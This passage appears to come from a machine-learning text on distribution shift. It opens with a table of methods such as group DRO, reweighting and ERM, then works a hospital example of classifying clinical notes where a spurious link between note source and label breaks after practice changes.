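| Unlabelled data from a known target | Weight the source by label if the label causes the inputs, or by input if the inputs determine the label. Try alignment only if the inputs hardly overlap. | For label weights, each label produces the same inputs in both places. For input weights, each input has the same label probabilities. Alignment needs matching features to mean the same label. | Label about 100 target examples and compare the adapted model with ERM on them. |
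| Group labels on the training data | ERM on data with balanced groups, or group DRO with a strong penalty or early stopping. | The target is a mixture of the same groups. | Measure each group's accuracy on new examples, including some from the place of use. |
| Several labelled environments | ERM with the label frequencies balanced across environments. Use an invariance method only if it does better on held-out environments. | The target differs from the training environments in the ways that they differ from each other. | Hold out each environment in turn and look at the worst result, ideally including one where the suspected correlation reverses. |
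| None of these | ERM on a strong pretrained model. | The pretrained features include the core ones, and no correlation that the model uses will reverse. | Edit the suspected features and collect counterexamples. |

Tan and colleagues describe a case that shows how to use the table. A hospital wants a model that finds clinical notes recording a conversation about a seriously ill patient's goals for care. The training notes come from palliative care specialists and from a random sample of emergency admissions. Later, the specialists start to screen every patient, so fewer of their notes record such a conversation. The emergency department opens a wing for intensive care planning, so more of its notes record one.

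Suppose each source supplies 1,000 training notes, and 80% of the specialists' notes and 10% of the emergency notes record a conversation. After the changes, the rates are 30% and 40%. A model that uses only the source, predicting a conversation for every specialist's note and none for emergency notes, is 85% accurate at first and 45% accurate later. If a model that reads the content is 80% accurate throughout, the source-only model would score higher on a random test split despite being much less accurate after the changes.

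Nobody has notes from after the changes, but every training note comes with its source and label, so the second row applies. The four groups have 800, 200, 100 and 900 notes. Cutting each group to the size of the smallest leaves 400 notes. Giving the groups equal total weight instead gives an effective sample size of about 920, but a large network would need early stopping or a strong penalty for the weighting to matter. Tan and colleagues compared 19 methods on text data and found that removing the link between source and label from the training data was a strong baseline. It makes sense to start with that and switch to group DRO only if it does better.

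The hospital should choose between models by worst-group accuracy. The model that recognises only the source scores 0% by this measure, because it misclassifies every specialist's note that has no conversation. Two reasonable models are harder to tell apart. If a fifth of the notes are set aside for validation, the smallest group has 20, and an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 9 points. With 100 notes, the standard error would be 4 points, but somebody would have to read about 800 emergency notes to find the other 80.

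Leaving out one source at a time would be a misleading check here, because a model trained on a single source cannot learn the link between source and label, and so could pass even if a model trained on both would fail. A better check is to resample the held-out notes, first removing that link and then reversing it, as in the test sets of Tan and colleagues.

Resampling old notes cannot test whether the new wing's notes will differ from old ones in the same group, as they might if the wing uses a different template. Once the wing opens, the hospital should label about 100 of its notes. If 40 of them record a conversation, accuracy on those 40 has a standard error of 6 to 8 points, so a fall from 80% to 60% would probably be noticeable. If accuracy does fall that far, the wing is a new environment, and the hospital should add labelled notes from it to the training data.
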